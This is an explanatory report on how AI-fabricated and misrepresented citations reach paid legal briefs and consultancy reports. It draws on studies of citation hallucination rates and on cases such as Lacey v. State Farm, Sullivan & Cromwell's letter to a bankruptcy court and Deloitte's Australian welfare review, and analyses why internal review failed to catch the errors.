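# Who catches AI errors in commissioned expert work, and why internal review misses them

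## How invented sources get into paid expert work

Commissioned expert work is writing that a client pays a specialist to produce and cannot easily judge, such as a consultancy's report to a ministry or a law firm's brief. Much of its authority comes from its sources, because a client who cannot weigh the argument can still see that it cites court decisions and studies, and will usually assume that somebody has read them. Since chatbots came into office use at the end of 2022, some of this work has cited sources that do not exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief that cited many court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Consultancies and government departments have since released reports that also cite invented sources.

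Commissioned expert work passes through five stages. In drafting, the producer (the firm, lawyer or office that puts its name to the work) puts together the text and its citations, now often with AI. Internal review is every check the producer makes before releasing the work. At client acceptance, the party that ordered the work approves it and pays. Publication or filing then makes the document available to other people, on a ministry's website or in a court's records. Finally, in outside reading, someone other than the producer and the client tests it, such as an opposing lawyer, a judge, an academic, a journalist or a company that scans documents for errors. Invented sources get in during drafting, and they reach the public only if both internal review and the client fail to stop them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that in litigation, when the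 people who file a document do not verify its citations, the job falls to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges.

A fabricated source is a cited work, case or quotation that does not exist. A misrepresented source is real but does not support the claim the document cites it for.

### Why a language model produces a source that does not exist

A language model writes by predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. Citations are easy to imitate because they follow a fixed format. An American case citation, for example, has two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model trained on millions of these can fill in every part with something that suits the topic, but nothing in the process checks the result against a catalogue. The citation tends to be correct if the work appeared often enough in the training text,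 but the model will produce a plausible citation even if it didn't.

The mistakes that models make fit this account. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages of published biomedical text and asked the models to supply it without web search. A consultant who asks a chatbot for a reference to support a finished paragraph sets much the same task. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and made-up co-authors. One model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Fifty of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference. The models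 rarely reproduced it, and when they fabricated a reference, it was usually a different one. Topaz and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with fresh generation rather than copying, but they do not claim to have established the mechanism.

Models rarely decline to answer, though that would be the safe course. Of the 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.8 (52% of prompts) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (15%) declined with any frequency. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four older models and likewise found that they kept generating references even as fewer of those references could be matched to a real work.

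Connecting a model to a search engine or a database helps because the model can then draw on real documents, but it still writes the citations itself. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined ten systems with web search, most of them from 2025 or earlier. (A "hallucination" is fluent but false output.) Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these systems cited had no record in the Wayback Machine, the main public archive of the web, and had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues suspect that a system working through many pages blends their addresses into a new one that looks right, but they could not test this without access to the systems' internals.

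AI products built for lawyers also hallucinate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier preregistered evaluation of commercial legal research tools that search a database before answering. These tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. General-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58%.

### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in court filings into five types. They constructed the wrong-page example below and took the others from real cases.

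| Error | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | A lookup |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | A lookup, comparing the names |
| Wrong page | A citation points to page 511 of a decision for a passage on page 514. | Opening the decision at that page |
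| Misquotation | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) on courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct, in words the decision does not contain. | Searching the full text |
| Misrepresented holding | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* as requiring plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision does not address the point. | Reading the decision |

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post on the same research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write that a database lookup exposes a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but a checker needs the decision itself to catch a wrong page, a misquotation or a misrepresented holding. The decision can be hard to get in a usable form, because free archives often lack the official page numbers found in the subscription databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

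Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a free service that checks whether cited cases exist by matching citations against more than 18 million in its archive, CourtListener. A made-up quotation attributed to a real case passes this check because the case exists. Thomson Reuters (2026), the publisher of Westlaw, likewise says of its own evaluations of legal AI that a fabricated case is fairly easy to recognize once someone tries to verify it, while a real case cited for a claim it does not support can be more dangerous because everything about it looks credible. Hicks adds two faults that fall outside the five types. A brief may cite a real case that has since been overturned, which a citator (a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision) can reveal. It may also concede a point unnecessarily, which only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

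The same types apply to a consultancy report if "study" replaces "case", but failing to find a study is weaker evidence of fabrication than failing to find a case. Topaz and colleagues searched four bibliographic indexes for every title and acknowledge that they could still have counted a real work as fabricated if all four indexes lacked it. Consultants also cite government papers and industry reports, many of which no index covers.

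### How often models invent citations

To test whether newer models invent fewer citations, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests to draft legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models, each once the default for free accounts. They checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025, an increase too large to put down to chance.

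These rates count only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so they understate the total error. But the test was harsh, because Liu and colleagues modelled the prompts on filings that courts had already flagged for hallucinations. It also gives little evidence about the paid tools a large firm would use. Newer models put more citations into each document and cited more obscure cases, which matters for anyone who has to check the output. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times; for GPT-4o models the figure fell as low as 105.

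Models released in 2026 still fabricate sources when they work from memory. In the biomedical test, the five models first released that year fabricated 35.3% of their answers and got every bibliographic field right in 31.8%. These results don't show a decline from GPT-5.1, because the task was different and probably harder. The models had to fill one particular gap, often in a passage whose original reference was itself fake. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the model, also working without search, gave more verifiable references when its reasoning effort was set higher.

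Access to search makes a large difference to how often models invent citations. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models in November on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions, with a search tool over the statutes in force when each case was decided. The 13 proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and versions of Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1, invented no citations or almost none. They did not always cite the right law. The court had relied on between 39% and 61% of the sections that the best of them cited, although the other sections were not necessarily wrong.

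A complete, official database of statutes is close to the best case for a search tool. A consultant's research assistant works on the open web, where results are worse. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study from the consultancy PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked.

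Those percentages call for caution because an AI model did the judging, and it marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. The researchers had first reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. The models tested date from the spring or earlier, and the autumn releases may well do better. Still, the two studies of models with search found a similar pattern. A drafter who uses a current model with a good search tool should expect few fabricated sources and a fair number of misrepresented ones, which can't be caught by checking only that the source exists.

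### The chance of at least one invention in a report

Even a low rate of invented citations matters in a long document. If each citation has probability p of being invented, independently of the others, a document with n citations contains at least one invented citation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At GPT-4o's best fabrication rate of 1.23%, an unchecked draft with 45 citations has about a 43% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.9877^45). At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance is 95%. To get it below 5%, the rate would have to drop to about 0.11%, or one fake in roughly 880 citations.

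The independence assumption is probably false, because fabrications tend to occur together. In an earlier audit of published papers, Topaz and colleagues found one article on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. If some drafts contain many fakes and most contain none, any single report is less likely to contain one than the formula implies for the same average rate. In the extreme case, where a draft's citations are either all real or all invented, the chance is p. With or without independence, a report with 45 citations contains an average of 0.55 fakes at the lower rate and about three at the higher.

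### The public record of court cases

The largest public record of such errors is a database of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. For the latest breakdown by country, Vaquill, a company that sells access to legal data, counted 2,184 cases as of 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. It found that 885 of the American cases concern people who represented themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. Only the lawyers' filings, well under half of the American cases, are commissioned expert work.

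Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, and Vaquill counted professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The database is a selected sample because it covers only court cases and leaves out allegations on which no court ruled, as well as fake citations that nobody noticed or that a firm caught in time. Outside the courts, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in research papers and conservatively estimated that they included 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

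New entries have become less frequent during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. In June, a paper by Liu and colleagues described the number of affected filings as growing steadily. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and the near-zero rates in the Thai test give this explanation some support. The most recent figures may still rise, since he adds decisions as he finds them. But if drafting tools now produce fewer fake cases and more real cases cited for the wrong point, judges would notice fewer errors even if just as many were being filed.

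## Why review inside the firm misses invented sources

A producer can remove an invented citation before sending out a document, and at a large law firm this is part of somebody's job. In Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter*, Joe Patrice describes the traditional method, in which a junior lawyer prints out every cited case and compares it with the brief, and then a mid-level lawyer does the same. Even the first check should catch a fake case, but fake cases have reached courts from firms with written rules on checking AI output. Firms rarely publicize the fakes they catch, so the known cases can show how internal review fails but not how often.

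### Sullivan & Cromwell's letter to the court

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the world, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. It represented liquidators from the British Virgin Islands tracing the assets of the Prince Group, a conglomerate accused of running scams from Cambodia. According to The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), the Prince Group's lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner identified some of the motion's errors in a public filing. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote to the judge to apologize.

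In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) conceded that the motion contained AI hallucinations and described its rules against them. Its lawyers can use AI tools only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracks who has completed them. In the training, the firm warns lawyers about invented cases and tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every citation from an AI program. The firm also has a procedure, separate from its AI rules, for reviewing the citations in its filings.

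A schedule attached to the letter has 42 entries correcting errors in six documents, and half of the entries are for the emergency motion. The errors include wrong page numbers, wrong volume numbers and, as Above the Law points out, quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that its citation review had then failed to find the errors. The review had also missed mistakes that he attributed at least partly to people, so its failure was not limited to AI text.

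The letter leaves out most of what another firm would need to know to avoid the same failure. Dietderich did not say who drafted the motion, which AI tool they used or which of the 21 corrections fixed AI errors. He also did not say whether anyone carried out the citation review. A review that "did not identify" an error may have been careless or may never have happened, and the two problems need different remedies. In *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?*, the legal commentator David Lat guessed that an associate was to blame, but Dietderich took responsibility himself and named nobody else.

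Even the distinction between AI errors and human ones depends on the firm's own judgement. It re-read its other filings in the case and concluded that none contained AI errors. But the corrections to one supporting declaration include new subtitles for reports by the United Nations and Amnesty International on scam compounds, and either a tired person or a language model could have got the originals wrong.

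### Lacey v. State Farm: two firms and no citation check

The failure in *Lacey v. State Farm* is much better documented, because three of the lawyers had to explain themselves under oath. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a suit against her insurer. In April 2025 they filed a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published the lawyers' declarations with an order by Michael Wilner, a retired judge it had appointed as special master to handle a dispute over documents.

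The trouble began with an outline from a partner at Ellis George, who was preparing for another trial due to start on the day of the brief's deadline. He compiled research notes using two AI products for lawyers and Google's Gemini, then emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. An associate there wrote the brief and verified the cases he had found himself, but not the ones in the outline, which he believed the Ellis George partner had already checked. A K&L Gates partner read the draft on the Saturday before the deadline and gave what he called high-level comments. He presumed that Ellis George, which had agreed to finalize and file the brief, would check the citations. The Ellis George partner assumed that the people drafting the brief would check them.

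When Wilner read the brief, he could not find one of the quotations or one of the cases, and he emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they filed a new version that fixed those two citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had been confident the problem was most likely limited to the items Wilner had raised. The lawyers checked every citation only after Wilner ordered them to account for what had happened. The check took no more than three days, so they could easily have done it from the start.

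### Gordon Rees: a policy, then a stricter one

Gordon Rees, an American firm with more than 1,600 lawyers, told a bankruptcy court in Alabama that since June 2023 it had forbidden them to release AI-generated material without verifying it (Gordon Rees, 2025). The firm's first known AI error came in July 2025, when one of its lawyers filed a motion with fabricated quotations and citations in the bankruptcy of Jackson Hospital. She told the judge that a younger attorney had started the motion and that she herself had finished it without checking the citations as she should have. She also denied that anyone had used AI.

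She later admitted that this denial was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025) reprints much of the judge's opinion, including her explanation that she had taken the case as a favour to a friend, had little experience of such matters and had no time to make up for it. The opposing lawyers had pointed out the false citations before the hearing. She replied with a supplemental brief that contained further errors, including a fabricated quotation that had appeared in the original motion and that she now attributed to a different case. The judge reprimanded her but found that the firm had taken reasonable steps.

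In September 2025 Gordon Rees adopted a stricter policy. Before filing any brief, its lawyers must check that each cited case is still good law and that the citation reflects what the case says. A lawyer can meet this requirement by confirming that a colleague on the case has done the check.

It is unclear whether the new policy worked. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes two later incidents. In December 2025 a magistrate judge in another case warned the firm's lawyer against filing AI-hallucinated citations, but the filing may have predated the September policy. Early in 2026 the opposing lawyers in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* accused Gordon Rees of inventing quotations and of citing decisions for the opposite of what they held. They said the same partner was responsible in the December case. The Redis brief seems to postdate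 the policy, but this is an opponent's accusation. The opposing lawyers also did not explicitly blame AI, and Above the Law notes that lawyers were stretching the meaning of cases long before ChatGPT.

### Errors that survive a warning

In both *Lacey* and the Jackson Hospital case, the lawyers filed more false material after being told about the first errors. Browne Jacobson's *When AI 'hallucinates' in court* describes a similar English case, *Cork v Smith*, in which AI hallucinations misled the court and the law firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator. The judge criticized the supervision and verification of the work, and a second explanation, again prepared with AI, that was still incorrect.

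The lawyers knew the risk, since it had just been demonstrated to them, but in *Lacey*, at least, they treated each flagged citation as an isolated slip. That is reasonable for typing errors. AI fabrications, however, tend to occur together, as Topaz and colleagues found in published papers, so one fake citation is a strong reason to open every other source in the document.

### Concord v. Anthropic: a check that missed the error

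In *Lacey* nobody checked the outline's citations before filing. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by music publishers against the company that makes Claude, a check took place and still failed. In 2025 an Anthropic data scientist submitted an expert declaration that cited a real article in *The American Statistician* but gave the wrong title and authors.

Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, explained the error in a sworn declaration that May. A colleague had found the article through a Google search, and the firm then asked Claude to format the reference from the link. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The firm checked the citations manually but missed this error, along with wording errors that Claude had introduced into other citations.

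Even when a person has chosen the source and asks a model only to format the reference, the model still writes out the title and names and can get them wrong. Topaz and colleagues saw much the same pattern in biomedical references. Anyone who followed the link would have reached a real and relevant article, and would have noticed the problem only by comparing the title and names word by word.

### Reading for the argument

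Most people who read a colleague's draft judge whether it is persuasive. In *Lacey*, the K&L Gates partner commented on the scope of the request and the choice of factual examples. Such a reading was unlikely to expose the fakes, because their legal content was mostly right. The brief cited a non-existent case, *Booth v. Allstate*, for the rule that an insurer cannot use legal privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. The lawyers told Wilner that the rule was correct and offered other authorities for it. Wilner accepted that the hallucinations were not far off on the law, although he thought this a weak defence. A language model tends to cite invented cases for points that real cases also support, so a reader who knows the field finds nothing to object to.

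This explains why a partner's reading misses invented sources, but not why a citation check does. Latham & Watkins checked citations specifically, and Sullivan & Cromwell had a procedure for doing so, though perhaps no one followed it.

Another explanation is that fluent text removes the usual signs of carelessness. Sloppy human work often contains visible mistakes, such as a missing page number or a misspelt name, that prompt a reviewer to look harder. An AI-generated citation is tidy whether or not the case exists. Wilner's experience fits this explanation, since he found the authorities in the *Lacey* brief persuasive until he looked them up. But both K&L Gates lawyers who reviewed the brief said they had not checked it because they relied on the reputation of the partner who sent the outline and of his firm, where the associate had once worked. The polished prose may only have given them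 no reason to question that trust.

### Each reviewer counts on another

When several people could perform a task, each may do less because the others are there. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Lacey* is an unusually clear example, in which three lawyers swore to versions of the same assumption. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025) reports another case, in which a judge ordered the lawyers for a patent owner, Lexos Media, to explain a brief with non-existent quotations and citations. Under the heading "Wait, I Thought You Were Going To Check It (x5)", FindLaw describes what appears to be the resulting ruling, from February 2026.

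The risk is greatest when the person who signs a document had no part in writing it. In *Dehghani v Castro* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, a lawyer bought a brief from a freelancer through an online marketplace, then signed and filed it without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. Many American courts also require a lawyer from another state to work with a lawyer admitted in that court (local counsel), who might not see a brief until it is ready to file.

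A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct after the court discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief from the year before, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Local counsel said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The late draft did not excuse him from his duty, although the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. To a court, an extra signature looks like an extra check, even if the signer had no time to review the brief.

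Adding a second reviewer can let more fake citations through if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of fake citations. A second, equally careful reviewer working independently would cut the share missed from 20% to 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only half, together they miss 25%.

Experiments in aviation psychology give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using an automated aid. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem the aid had failed to flag, and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

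Gordon Rees's September policy addresses part of the problem by requiring a lawyer who did not check the citations to confirm that somebody else did. If the K&L Gates partner had asked, the partner would probably have learned that nobody had checked. But under the policy a lawyer can still rely on a colleague's word, which does not help if the colleague checked carelessly.

### Deadlines, and AI text that nobody labelled

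Most of these lawyers were short of time. Sullivan & Cromwell was filing an emergency motion, and the Gordon Rees lawyer admitted that she did not have the hours the case needed. In *Lacey*, the Ellis George partner blamed the missing check on haste to meet the deadline. An amended version of that brief had garbled typing in the middle of its fake quotation, which suggests that no lawyer read the final text. Citation checking is vulnerable to time pressure because it usually comes last. There is little point in checking sources that will change again before filing, so a late draft leaves less time for the check.

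Even so, the evidence that deadlines cause these failures is weak. Lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to blame lack of time, and nearly all filings are written to deadlines, including the great majority that contain no fake citations. Showing that haste matters would require comparing the error rates of rushed and unrushed filings from the same firm.

In *Lacey* the reviewers also could not tell which citations came from AI. K&L Gates blocks its lawyers from each AI tool until they complete training for it, and neither of the two who worked on the brief had access. Another firm emailed them the invented cases. Wilner held that sending the material without disclosing its origin had put them at risk, but he also criticized them for not checking it.

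Rules specific to AI are the only ones that fail when a reviewer doesn't know a passage's origin. Sullivan & Cromwell's manual tells lawyers to verify what they receive from an AI program, but a reviewer can't follow that instruction without knowing which passages came from one. A rule that covers every citation applies whatever the source. If the K&L Gates associate had treated the outline's cases as he treated his own, their source would not have mattered.

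### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Law firms rely heavily on training to counter it, but a recent trial gives reason to doubt that training is enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

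The trial was small and did not include untrained doctors, so training may still have reduced the harm. The aviation experiment did test training. Participants who had learned about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report.

The best-known experiment on consultants had a similar result to the medical trial. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with about 60% and 70% in the two groups with AI.

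These experiments apply better to the person who drafts with AI than to the person who reviews the draft. The doctors and consultants knew they were dealing with AI, and their tasks called for difficult judgements. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that AI was involved, and looking up a case takes a few minutes and very little judgement. Automation bias may well explain why the Ellis George partner believed that his notes reflected current law, but it can't explain why his colleagues never opened the cases. Above the Law argues that reviewers are less strict with a draft once AI is part of the workflow, which is plausible, but the article offers no evidence.

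### Sound rules that individuals broke?

Gordon Rees gave the court a simpler explanation, that the problem would not have arisen if its lawyer had followed the 2023 policy. Sullivan & Cromwell likewise said that its rules were clear and rigorous but its lawyers had not followed them. Judges have shown some sympathy for this view. Gordon Rees cited *Johnson v. Dunn*, another Alabama case, in which the judge found that a different firm had acted reasonably even though its lawyers had used ChatGPT in breach of its policy. In *Hill v. Workday*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) wrote that an apparent AI case was fundamentally about a "simple failure" to check citations.

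The firms' own investigations give this explanation some support. The firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* checked two years of filings involving the lawyers at fault, in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court, and found no more hallucinated citations. Gordon Rees checked its lawyer's other filings and found one more affected case. If review were failing everywhere, these searches should have turned up more. But both firms looked only at lawyers who were already implicated, and Sullivan & Cromwell reported only on its filings in the same bankruptcy, so none of these searches could show how many errors other lawyers had filed unnoticed.

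Other facts don't fit this explanation well. The K&L Gates lawyers did not break their firm's AI rules, since they used no AI. Latham & Watkins did carry out its check, but missed the error. A firm that relies on a rule also needs a way to learn when a lawyer has ignored it. Gordon Rees's management heard about the Jackson Hospital filings only after the judge's order of 28 August, a week after the opposing lawyers had set out the false citations in court papers.

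Better evidence could separate the two explanations. If the rules are sound and a few individuals ignore them, fake citations should be concentrated in those individuals' work and almost absent from documents that somebody has properly checked. If the review process itself is weak, fake citations should also appear in the work of lawyers who followed every rule. A firm could test this by checking a random sample of past filings from lawyers it has no reason to suspect. It could also plant a few fake citations in drafts, count how many its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before filing.

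The simplest evidence would be a record of who opened each cited source and when. It would show whether a failed review had been careless or had never happened. Sullivan & Cromwell can tell which of its lawyers completed the training on AI, but Dietderich's letter mentions no comparable record of who checked the citations in the motion.

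## Government reports: what clients accepted and readers found

The client can still reject a report that has passed internal review. In 2025, two governments accepted reports from the consultancy Deloitte that contained fabricated sources. The Australian case is better documented because the department that commissioned the report later released much of its correspondence with the firm under freedom of information law.

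### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties in Australia

On 23 December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte Australia, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework consists of the rules and software that suspend people's benefits when they fail to meet requirements such as looking for work. Deloitte was to compare the software's code with the law and government policy. It delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report dated 4 July.

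Most press accounts say the report came out in July. But Johnson (2025), in *Deloitte to part repay government over dodgy AI report*, quotes the department's secretary, Natalie James, as saying that it went onto the department's website on 14 August. If that is right, the report had been public for only eight days when the Australian Financial Review ran its first story about the errors on 22 August.

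Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had contacted the newspaper. The first error he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of it, and the title seemed to be outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press (2025) that he knew at once it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". He eventually found up to 20 errors. Patrick reports in *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* that Rudge went to the newspaper after realising that the report used colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work.

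DEWR (2025) released the journalist's enquiry to the department, along with other documents. Burton Crawford had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. An article attributed to another legal scholar, Carolyn Adams, did not seem to exist either. A fourth reference gave a false title for a real article by Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, and the journalist questioned whether the article supported the recommendation that cited it.

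Rudge then found an error he considered more serious in the report's discussion of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte quoted a "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26, on the government's duty to prove that a debt is owed. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) reports that the judge's name is Davies, that her orders contain no such words and that they have no paragraph 25 or 26. The case number Deloitte gave belongs to an unrelated migration case. Rudge pointed out that misquoting a judge misstates the law to a government that was paying for advice on whether its system was lawful.

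### How Deloitte's explanation changed

On 22 August, Deloitte assured the department in writing that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the newspaper asked about the *Amato* quotation. A deputy secretary at the department then asked Deloitte to check every reference and citation and to give her a personal assurance that it would verify the corrected report before sending it.

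The firm gave a fuller account on 2 September in a letter to the Department of Finance, which was considering whether the errors amounted to a reportable event under the government's contract. According to the letter, released by the Department of Finance (2025), the project team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, just before issuing the documents. The team used them to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format citations from a source list and a set of draft citations. Everyone on the team had received training on the importance of checking AI output against the source material. Deloitte said its review of the output had corrected some but not all of the errors.

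According to this account, the failure lay in the quality of the review. In a letter of apology on 14 October, however, the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if somebody looked over the citations without opening the sources, but neither letter describes what the reviewers did.

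Deloitte also told Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary, replied on 8 September that nobody had told her department that AI had caused the errors, and she asked Deloitte to correct the statement. She also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of its fee, arguing that the payment depended on a report of professional quality and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was A$97,587.11 including tax, or about 22% of the total.

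Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, and the department posted it on Friday 3 October, at the start of a long weekend in much of Australia. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes. Deloitte also disclosed in the new version that it had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, running on the department's own systems.

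The GPT-4o tools in that disclosure had helped to analyse the software's code, with the department's prior approval. Their use does not explain the fake citations. Deloitte's covering letter lists a note about this approved use among the changes to the report, but no note about the AI tools that had completed the citations.

Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that the revised report contained new citation errors. A third version replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

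The Department of Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the firm's work (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). In December 2025 Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the code of conduct for government suppliers, and DEWR officials told senators that a breach could lead to further repayments. The partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm.

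### A health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar failure in a longer and more expensive report. In May 2025 the government of Newfoundland and Labrador released Deloitte's 526-page plan to address the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. The government had paid just under C$1.6 million for it, in eight instalments.

The plan had been public for about six months when The Independent, a local news outlet, reported on 22 November that it cited nonexistent papers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) summarizes the investigation. Some of the papers were attributed to real researchers, including people who said they had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher at Dalhousie University, told The Independent that a paper listed under her name did not exist and that she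 had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Another reference cited a paper in the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, but a search of the journal's database did not find it.

Deloitte Canada said it stood behind its recommendations and would make a small number of citation corrections. It denied using AI to write the report but said it had "selectively used" AI to support a few research citations. Two days after the story appeared, the original report was still on the government's website, and neither the premier's office nor the health department had commented publicly. The party that commissioned the report had lost power by then, so the new government had less reason to be embarrassed by it.

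### Reports that governments wrote themselves

When a government writes its own report, no separate client has to accept the work before it comes out. The best-known example is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, which a commission chaired by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released on 22 May 2025. A week later the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the report's more than 500 cited sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, one of the cited researchers NOTUS contacted, said she had not written the paper attributed to her. Some of the web addresses in the references also contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations.

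The White House attributed the problems to formatting and posted a corrected version. The health department said the substance of the report had not changed. Both responses closely resemble Deloitte's, although in this case no firm had a fee at stake.

South Africa's government went further and withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. At least 6 of the draft's 67 sources were invented. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) discusses five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments. A government that withdraws a document doesn't have to argue that its conclusions hold without its sources. Withdrawal is also easier for a draft than for a finished report that officials have started to act on.

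### What the readers knew

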